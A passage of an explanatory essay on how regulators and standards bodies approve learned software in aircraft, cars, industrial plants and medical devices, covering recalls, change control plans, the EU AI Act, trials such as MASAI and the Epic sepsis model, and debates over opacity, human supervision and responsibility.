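The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggested in 2024 guidance that engineers trace requirements to the data instead of the code. They list the operating conditions, such as rain or low sun, show that the training and test data cover them, and test the trained network on data not used in training. They test it again after converting it for the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its outputs. This gives an assessor something to inspect at every step, but the link between the data and the network's behaviour is only statistical.

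In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the consultation would last three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. The specifications have no force until EASA adopts them.

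The standards bodies SAE International, in America, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft that contain learned software. It was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Like DO-178C, it describes a development process, with added steps for data and training.

None of these documents provides a way to approve software that learns in flight. DO-178C assumes that the program in the aircraft is the one engineers verified. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only networks whose weights are fixed at approval, and the first issue of the joint standard is limited in the same way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also separates "learned" from "learning" AI. An airline therefore couldn't use a network like the one that kept learning on NASA's F-15, even with a limiter on its commands,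 unless a regulator agreed to special conditions.

### Cars

American law doesn't require the government to approve a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards, and the regulator can demand a recall later. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists topics that the safety case has to address, including many that developers might forget, and requires an independent assessor to check the argument, but it sets no pass mark or number of test miles. It therefore applies to learned driving software as easily as to hand-written software. Its weakness is that two assessors may disagree about whether the same argument is good enough.

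ISO 26262, an international standard for cars, covers faults such as a short circuit or a programming error. The later ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, for instance when a camera works perfectly but the software mistakes a cyclist for a shadow. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. Engineers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the data used to develop it, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitor the component in use. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish before it has the agreement needed for a full standard.

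Even frozen driving software has to change when it turns out to be wrong. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while it was being towed at an odd angle. Both cars ran the same software, so both mispredicted how the truck would move. Waymo updated its fleet within weeks. When it later filed a formal recall of the old version, covering 444 vehicles, every car was already running the new one, which had a much shorter record on the road.

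Countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules, including those in the EU, check the updating process as well. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to know which software each vehicle runs and to work out whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the authority must extend the approval before the update goes out.

### Industrial plants and infrastructure

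IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million hours, and SIL 4 allows between one in 100 million hours and one in a billion hours. The standard also lists development techniques and rates each for each level.

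One of these tables, from the 2010 edition, covers software architecture. Engineers often cite it as a ban on AI, but its wording is narrower. Two of its rows are "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which means using AI to decide how to respond to a fault, and "dynamic reconfiguration", which means moving tasks to other hardware after a fault. The standard makes no recommendation about either at SIL 1 and rates both as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. An engineer who uses either technique above SIL 1 has to record the reasons and agree them with the assessor.

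Neither row mentions a network that estimates pressure or recognises a person near a machine. The second row, on dynamic reconfiguration, does apply to much of organic computing, including the factory that reassigns a broken machine's jobs. The IEC was still working on a third edition in 2025.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with AI more directly and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify the properties that matter and find other methods to establish them. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only gives diagnostic information, helps during development, or runs in a part of the plant that cannot affect safety. A very opaque network might therefore be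 acceptable for planning maintenance but not for closing a valve.

The report contains no requirements, and it does not specify how an engineer proves that a particular network belongs to Class II. ISO and IEC began work on TS 22440, a successor that includes requirements.

In December 2025, cyber-security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is legally non-binding guidance on using AI in the control systems of power stations, waterworks and factories. The agencies advised operators to use AI only where its benefits justify the added risk, to keep people responsible for its decisions, and to be able to continue operating without it. They also said that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such systems.

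### Medical devices and their recalls

Regulators have approved far more learned software in medicine than in any other field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of AI-based medical devices, which had 1,614 entries at its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA authorised 42 of them in the two decades up to 2015 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters are for radiology, and many are not life-critical. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries for terms related to AI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives the same total and says that none of the devices used generative AI.

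About 97 per cent of such devices authorised up to late 2023 reached the market through a route called 510(k), rather than through a prescribed software process or a full safety case. Under 510(k), the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety. This comparison is reasonable evidence for a new bandage but much weaker evidence for a neural network, because two networks with the same purpose and similar average scores can fail on different patients.

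In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 devices then on the list with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of these. Of all the recalls, 43.4 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

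Part of that difference could reflect how new the devices were, since a device cleared in 2023 had no time for a late recall. But Lee and colleagues also estimated the time to first recall, using a method that allows for this. About 3.4 per cent of devices were recalled in the first year, and another 3.1 per cent over the next two years combined. Recalls therefore clustered early, which suggests that ordinary use quickly exposed faults that were not apparent in the evidence for clearance.

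Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer, medical field and period of clearance. Careful companies may both run more trials and build better devices, so this doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. A recall also doesn't mean that anyone was injured, and some recalls concerned physical hazards that may have been unrelated to the AI. The low overall recall figure is only mildly reassuring, because a manufacturer can recall a device only after somebody notices the fault.

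### Why freezing the software is not enough

MedTech Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the American market were "locked", meaning their software was frozen. Freezing makes approval possible because patients get the same software that the assessor examined, but the hospital using it can still change.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a program that the University of Michigan's hospital used to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Covid arrived, the mix of patients changed and the program, which nobody had altered, produced so many false alerts that the hospital switched it off in April 2020. Slower changes, such as a new scanner or a younger population, are harder to notice because no single day looks unusual.

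Letting the program learn from new patients can fail as a remedy, because its own warnings change what happens to those patients. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain blood result would develop sepsis if left untreated. The program warns the doctors, they treat everyone early, and only ten develop it. If the program then learns from the hospital's records, in which only 10 per cent of patients with that result developed sepsis, it may stop giving the warning that kept the number low.

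The manufacturer could instead retrain the program itself, test the result and ask for approval each time, but approval can take months. IntuitionLabs gives a median of 142 days from submission to clearance for AI devices in 2025, and Carvalho (2025) notes that some approvals take over a year. A manufacturer that retrained every month would have four or five versions awaiting approval at once, each partly out of date before any patient benefited.

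So a frozen program is known but its surroundings change, whereas continuous learning gives patients a program that nobody has examined. Updates carry risks too. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence*, another study of recalls, found that software changes contributed substantially to recalls.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety. With a plan, it asks the FDA to approve specified future changes together with the original device. The agency explained the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

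- A description of each planned change, including whether people or software will carry it out and whether every device gets the same version.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with the pass marks set in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program for intensive care. It reads a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

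The FDA does not set the numbers, so suppose the original program detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows that figure to fall by at most two percentage points, to 88 per cent. In the test, the retrained program gives far fewer false alarms and detects 89.5 per cent of emergencies. Whether it passes depends on how many emergencies the test includes. With 1,000, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 87.9 per cent, so the update fails. With 2,000, the lower limit is 88.4 per cent, so the update passes and the manufacturer may release it, change the label and tell users without asking the FDA again.

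In this example, every new version is compared with the original device. If each version only had to come within two points of the one before it, ten updates could lower detection from 90 per cent to 70 without breaking the rule.

The FDA then supposes that the retrained program can also predict an emergency before it begins. The plan contains no test for predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can advertise the ability. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results by a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It also needs a new authorisation, even though its plan included the change. A manufacturer that departs from its plan and sells the result without a new authorisation may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can have seized.

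A real case shows how much depends on the pass mark. Fibresolve is a program that looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs, in CT scans. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an update made under its plan. The new version also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the old version when those data are missing. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

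| | Old version | New version | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan allowed the new version to be up to ten points worse, so it passed easily. The gain of 3.6 points is three patients and could be chance, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. A ten-point margin is generous when the earlier version found only 41 per cent of cases. In a large enough test, a version that found 32 per cent could have passed.

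Using the same 300 patients for both versions makes the comparison fairer, and none of them was in the training data. But if a company tests one candidate after another on the same patients and keeps the best one, the test becomes part of the selection, as it did for Ofria's self-copying programs. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve, so an independent test on new patients would be stronger evidence.

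Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues found them in only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. The public documents for about a quarter of the 43 lacked at least one element the FDA recommends. The share is rising, however. IntuitionLabs cites a count of 30 plans among 295 devices cleared in 2025, or about 10 per cent.

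A change control plan works only if testing can show whether the new version is safe enough. That is possible for the intensive-care alarm, because a hospital group sees thousands of emergencies, but not for a flight controller that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours. Testing is also harder when each hospital gets its own version, which the FDA permits in principle. If a hospital has only 40 patients with a rare condition and none of them comes to harm, it can rule out only harm rates above about 7 per cent.

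### Approving the way a device learns

The FDA will also consider plans in which the software updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far it may change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan does not give software general permission to keep learning by itself.

A limited form of adaptation is already in life-critical use. The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with only the wearer's body weight and then keeps adjusting its doses to that person. Its designers wrote the rule for these adjustments, and the rule stays the same for everyone. A clinical trial could therefore test the adaptation by giving the pump to many people and observing what happened as it adapted to each one.

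The main trial, which the Bionic Pancreas Research Group published in 2022, compared 219 wearers with 107 people on their usual treatment for 13 weeks. Average blood sugar improved among the wearers. They had 17.7 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 person-years, compared with 10.8 among people on usual treatment, but the difference could easily be chance in such a short trial. Ruling out a rare dangerous result would take a much larger trial. A neural network that could change all its weights would be even harder to test, because it could adapt in many more ways than would occur during a trial.

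### The European AI Act

The AI Act classes many life-critical uses of AI as "high-risk". These include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, as well as AI in products that already need an outside assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The Act's requirements don't apply directly to AI in aircraft and cars, but the EU must take them into account when it writes rules for those industries, as EASA has begun to do.

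The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout each system's life, use suitable and representative data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, and give users adequate instructions. Providers must design the system to be accurate, robust and secure, and to allow human oversight. They must also monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. These duties combine a prescribed process with some elements of a safety case, though the Act doesn't require a single argument that the system is safe enough.

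None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The Act has rules for systems that keep learning. Their providers have to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort the data it later learns from, as in the sepsis example. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the provider's definition of these changes has to be. If "the system may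 retrain on new patients" were enough, the exception would cover almost any change.

EU medical device law has no such exception so far. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that manufacturers often sell a frozen model because reassessment is expensive, and that the reform would introduce change control plans like the American ones. These plans would still cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee, which would exclude a pandemic.

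### Renewing the safety case while the system runs

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a way to deal with unforeseen changes. An ordinary safety case describes a system and its surroundings as they were at approval. In a dynamic one, engineers identify the claims they are least sure of and attach a measurement to each. If the measurements contradict a claim, the engineers reassess the argument and respond, for example by keeping cars off the road in heavy rain. UL 4600 already requires measurements of this kind, called safety performance indicators.

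Suppose a safety case claims that a car's camera software misses no more than one in 1,000 of the pedestrians that its laser scanner detects. The engineers should then see at most about ten misses in 10,000 pedestrians. Twenty would occur by chance less than once in 200 times, so they would have good reason to suspect that something had changed. A large fleet could collect this evidence quickly.

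Deaths are far too rare to serve as such a warning, even in a fleet the size of Waymo's, so engineers have to rely on frequent minor events. These are useful only if they rise and fall with the rare serious ones. In the pedestrian example, the count leaves out the pedestrians both sensors miss, who are in the most danger.

In medicine, measurements of a program's accuracy often come late. A hospital may not learn whether a scan-reading program was right until after a biopsy or months of follow-up, and it seldom does biopsies on patients the program cleared.

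For frozen software, a dynamic safety case is clearly better than one that is never updated, because it can show that the software's surroundings have changed. Engineers can then withdraw the software, restrict it or prepare an update. A dynamic safety case helps much less with adaptive software, which may change several times before a fleet has passed 10,000 pedestrians.

Some researchers want software to update the safety case automatically as well. A computer can recalculate a failure rate every hour, but it can't decide whether the test data still represent the streets, or whether somebody has overlooked a hazard. People have to make those judgements, which takes days or weeks. An approving body could authorise the rules for recalculation in advance, but that would amount to another change control plan, with the same difficulty over unforeseen changes. The system also needs a safe state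 to fall back on when its safety case fails, which a pacemaker doesn't have.

Lee and colleagues suggested a slower form of renewal for medical devices, in which a clearance would expire unless the manufacturer produced confirming data from the device's use. This would not catch a sudden change like the one in Michigan, but a person would review the evidence, and the manufacturer would bear the burden of showing that the device still works.

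## Relying on software that nobody can explain

After a regulator approves a device for general use, the doctor still has to decide whether to follow its advice about one patient, and the passenger has to decide whether to get into the taxi. They can't judge the network by looking inside it, and few of them have read the evidence that persuaded the regulator, so they need some other reason to rely on it.

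### Trust that matches performance

Trust is a person's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the thing they trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, and a nurse may distrust an alarm but respond every time because the hospital requires it.

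Engineers sometimes confuse trust with trustworthiness. Steghöfer and colleagues listed six facets of trust in self-organising systems, including safety, security and reliability. Those three are properties of the system, whether or not anyone trusts it. A well-designed screen can increase trust without making the software any safer.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See used "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. Operators at some paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

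Users need to know when a program is reliable, as well as how reliable it is on average. Suppose a program correctly reads 95 per cent of the scans from a hospital's new scanner and 75 per cent of those from its old one, and each scanner produces half of the scans. A doctor who expects the program to be right 85 per cent of the time has the correct average, but relies on it too little for the new scanner and too much for the old one. Lee and See called this poor resolution.

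People rarely get the figures they need from personal experience. By the 3/*T* rule, a passenger who has taken 100 driverless taxis without harm can rule out only a risk above about 3 per cent per ride. A radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for two years. Kraus (2019) noted in *The more you know*, a paper on highly automated driving, that little research existed on the psychological processes by which trust comes to match performance. Users therefore depend on evidence that others have collected, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that evidence has to include an explanation.

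### Whether reliance requires an explanation

The case against using opaque software in medicine runs roughly as follows:

- A doctor may act on a recommendation only with good reason to believe that it is right.
- A good reason has to include an account of how the software reached the recommendation.
- Nobody can give such an account for opaque software.
- So doctors may not act on its recommendations.

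Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, rejected the demand that software be explainable in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors were justified in prescribing both because patients got better. Plausible explanations have also led to harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much surrounding tissue, on the theory that this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concluded that generally preferring simpler but less accurate programs would lead to more deaths.

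Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. On their view, a doctor may believe a result if a reliable process produced it. They listed four signs of reliability:

- The program's results agree with known solutions and experimental data.
- The results do not depend on quirks of one particular model.
- Similar programs have a record of success.
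- Experts in the field endorse it.

Durán and Jongsma also argued that explanations can't remove opacity. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque.

The formal definition of a reliable program is too weak for life-critical use. It requires only that the program's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable program that has been lucky so far. It sets no minimum for that likelihood, so a chemotherapy program could satisfy it and still give the wrong dose far too often. The four signs need numbers, such as a limit on dangerous errors.

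In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agreed that explanations by a second program are unreliable. If an explanation matched the original program perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which. Some explanations of image classifiers highlight the part of the picture that the network used. In Rudin's example, the highlighted areas were almost the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so they didn't show why the network chose the dog.

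Rudin concluded that engineers should build models that people can read in the first place. She called it a myth that such models are always less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS considers more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate. Complexity also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain an error.

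Rudin suggested forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. This is compatible with much of what London wrote, because he objected to giving up accuracy, which her rule wouldn't require. In practice, they disagree about how often such a model exists. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and blood pressure. She accepted that neural networks have a large advantage with images, which most approved medical AI is used to analyse, but she thought engineers could make even these networks partly readable without losing accuracy.

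Rich Caruana and colleagues found that programs trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the rating to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Caruana's team could see and correct this problem in a readable model. They decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that they could not see.

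London replied that the rating was a correct prediction under existing care, that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision, and that a trial of that decision would expose the danger. This is a good answer, but the trial would expose the danger by harming patients, whereas someone reading the model could find it beforehand. Rudin describes another case, in which a network that read chest X-rays was using the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine. Testing on more X-rays from the same hospitals might never have revealed this.

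The comparison with drugs also has limits. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, but a program's reliability may not. They imagined a program that learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep sending people from that area for unnecessary surgery, and nobody can easily tell that a removed tumour would have been harmless. Doctors can rely on an unexplained program if trials show that it works, but they therefore need fresh evidence more often than for a drug.

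### A large trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is one of the best tests of an opaque program in ordinary care. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned each woman's mammogram either to this standard reading or to an AI system first. The system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

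The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final figures, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gave the underlying counts:

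| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. The measured rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. ecancer reported that AI reduces these cancers by 12 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance.

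The improvement in the share of cancers found at screening is unlikely to be due to chance. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years, so most of the extra cancers would have appeared later than that or never. Finding a slow cancer early may save a life, but treating one that would never have caused illness is a harm. Later screening rounds should help to show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

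An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading work. MASAI therefore gives hospitals good reason to use this system in this way, although nobody can explain its individual risk scores. It doesn't justify using the system alone, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial involved one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

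### The Epic sepsis model

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis program made by Epic, a major supplier of hospital record software. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the program. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test of it on 38,455 pre-pandemic stays at the Michigan hospital, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis.

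The Michigan test measured how often the program scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random scoring would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported between 76 and 83 per cent, but the test found 63. At a typical alert setting, the program raised an alarm in 18 per cent of hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

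The program looked reliable by two of Durán and Jongsma's signs, since it was widely used and experts at many hospitals had accepted it. Neither fact was strong evidence without measured results. The program was a fairly simple weighted formula, not a neural network, and it was opaque to doctors because Epic kept the details secret. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* counts this lack of disclosure as a separate type of opacity. A company can end it by publishing the formula, whereas publishing the weights of a large network explains very little.

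In 2022 Epic released a revised version with a new definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. In 2024 another Michigan team showed that the measured accuracy of Epic's program depended heavily on which scores were counted. The program ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62 per cent when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent for those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the program's apparent skill came from information that existed because doctors already suspected an infection.

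Even a poor predictor may help if staff respond well to it. A randomised comparison published in 2022 covered about 600 emergency patients at a hospital in Cleveland. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw Epic's alerts received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Hospitals therefore need to measure patients' outcomes as well as the program's accuracy.

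### Other hospitals and later years

A trial measures the average effect of a program on the people in it, with their doctors and equipment. Some results change elsewhere even if the program works equally well. If a share *p* of patients has sepsis, the chance that an alarm is correct is

P(sepsis | alarm) = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

where *s* is the share of sepsis patients who set off the alarm and *c* is the share of other patients who don't. The Michigan figures were about 33 per cent for *s* and 83 per cent for *c*. With *p* at 7 per cent, roughly one alarm in eight is correct. In a hospital where only 2 per cent of patients have sepsis, the same program would be right about once in 26 alarms, and nurses might reasonably stop listening.

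Often *s* and *c* change as well, because the new hospital has different scanners or records its patients differently. A hospital can check this by running the program for a while and recording its advice without showing it to the doctors. But this again requires many cases. To measure the share of breast cancers found at screening to within five percentage points, a clinic needs about 250 cancers. At the rate in MASAI, it would have to screen around 31,000 women and wait two years for the interval cancers. Small clinics would have to pool their results.

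Trial results can also go out of date. The MASAI trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and its main result appeared in January 2026. By then a supplier may have replaced the software, and clinics may have bought new machines. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, called for continuous monitoring wherever health services introduce AI.

### The human supervisor

Hospitals and carmakers often respond to doubts about opaque software by keeping a person in charge. Blackman reviewed the published arguments in 2025 and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI. Durán and Jongsma also wanted doctors to assess each recommendation. A human supervisor, like a runtime monitor, helps only by catching the software's mistakes.

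A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues suggests that people often miss software's errors. The team asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct answer about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20 per cent for the least experienced and 46 per cent for the most experienced. The laboratory setting may have exaggerated the effect, as nobody's health was at stake. But errors are rarer in real use, and people find it hard to stay alert for rare events.

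Explanations don't reliably prevent complacency in the people who supervise software. Véliz and colleagues wondered whether doctors would be less complacent if they could retrace a recommendation, and regarded it as an open empirical question whether opaque programs make complacency worse. A recent review, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, notes that explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. An explanation does harm if it raises trust in a wrong answer. A hospital could instead test how well its supervisors catch errors by occasionally inserting cases with known ones. Airport security tests its screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

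In a moving vehicle, the supervisor also has very little time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulated self-driving car. Drivers who were reading when the car signalled them to take over needed a median of about six seconds, and the slowest took 21. There was no emergency, and people react faster to an urgent alarm. But a car at 20 metres per second covers 120 metres in six seconds, nearly three times the distance it needs to stop on a dry road. In the 2018 Uber crash, investigators found that the safety driver looked back at the road about one second before the car hit the pedestrian. A person can choose a route or decide to stop using a faulty system, but can't react fast enough to replace an automatic brake.

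### Skills that fade

Supervisors may also lose the ability they need to correct the software. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of this at four Polish colonoscopy centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen at the end of 2021, and afterwards used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń's team compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after:

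| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. They may have grown used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them.

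However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment didn't capture. The detection rate with AI, in the third row of the table, was lower than the rate before AI arrived, although AI of this kind raises detection in most randomised trials. That difference could be chance, or something unrelated to skill could have reduced detection on all days. The study is a good reason to investigate loss of skill, but it is weak evidence about the size of the loss, and three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

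A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then measure how well both groups perform without it. In the meantime, hospitals can schedule regular work without AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration took a similar precaution in 2013, when it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Such practice matters most where people are supposed to take over during a failure, because someone who never practises is a less reliable backup than planners assume.

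### What patients and passengers should know

*A dialectical lens for AI and medical humanities* (2026) argues that opacity can turn informed consent into a formality, because patients can't understand the logic behind a treatment plan. That claim is too strong as a general rule. Few patients understand how an MRI scanner works, but they can still consent to a scan if they know its purpose, its risks and the alternatives. Durán and Jongsma held that doctors need to be able to explain the treatments and what they would mean for the patient, but don't need to explain the algorithm.

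The objection is stronger when a program recommends what to do. Durán and Jongsma gave the example of software that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to be safe, and both may believe the same prediction. Véliz and colleagues worried that a program recommending chemotherapy could hide such a choice, for instance by ranking a longer life above less pain, so that the patient wouldn't know there was anything to discuss.

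The makers of learned software can disclose much about it without explaining its weights. They chose what the program should aim for, so they can state, for example, that it ranks treatments by expected survival. They can also publish how often it is wrong, for which patients, and compared with what. Patients should be able to find out that learned software contributed to a decision, whether a person checked the result, and what happens if they decline. To be honest with patients, the makers of many devices will also have to tell them that nobody has published a test on people like them.

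Passengers need similar facts. The operator should tell them where and in what weather the car may drive, how its injury record compares with that of human drivers, and whether staff can intervene. A passenger who knows this can choose another taxi. A cyclist beside the car has no such choice, and neither does a household whose water supply depends on learned software. Consent can't justify putting them at risk, so a public authority has to set limits on that risk on their behalf and publish the evidence that operators are meeting them.

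## Who is morally responsible when the software fails

Any risk limit above zero allows some failures. When one kills somebody, people ask who was responsible, and they may mean several different things.

Suppose a nurse fits an insulin pump, and its learned software then gives the patient an overdose. The nurse is causally responsible in a small way, because the overdose wouldn't have happened if she hadn't fitted the pump. She isn't to blame, since she followed the instructions and had no reason to expect harm. The manufacturer has a duty to answer for the overdose by explaining it to the patient and defending its own decisions. It also has a duty to prevent a repetition, for instance by withdrawing the software. It has both duties even if everyone who worked on the pump was careful. Whether it must also pay compensation is a legal question, and a company can sometimes be liable without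 anyone being found at fault.

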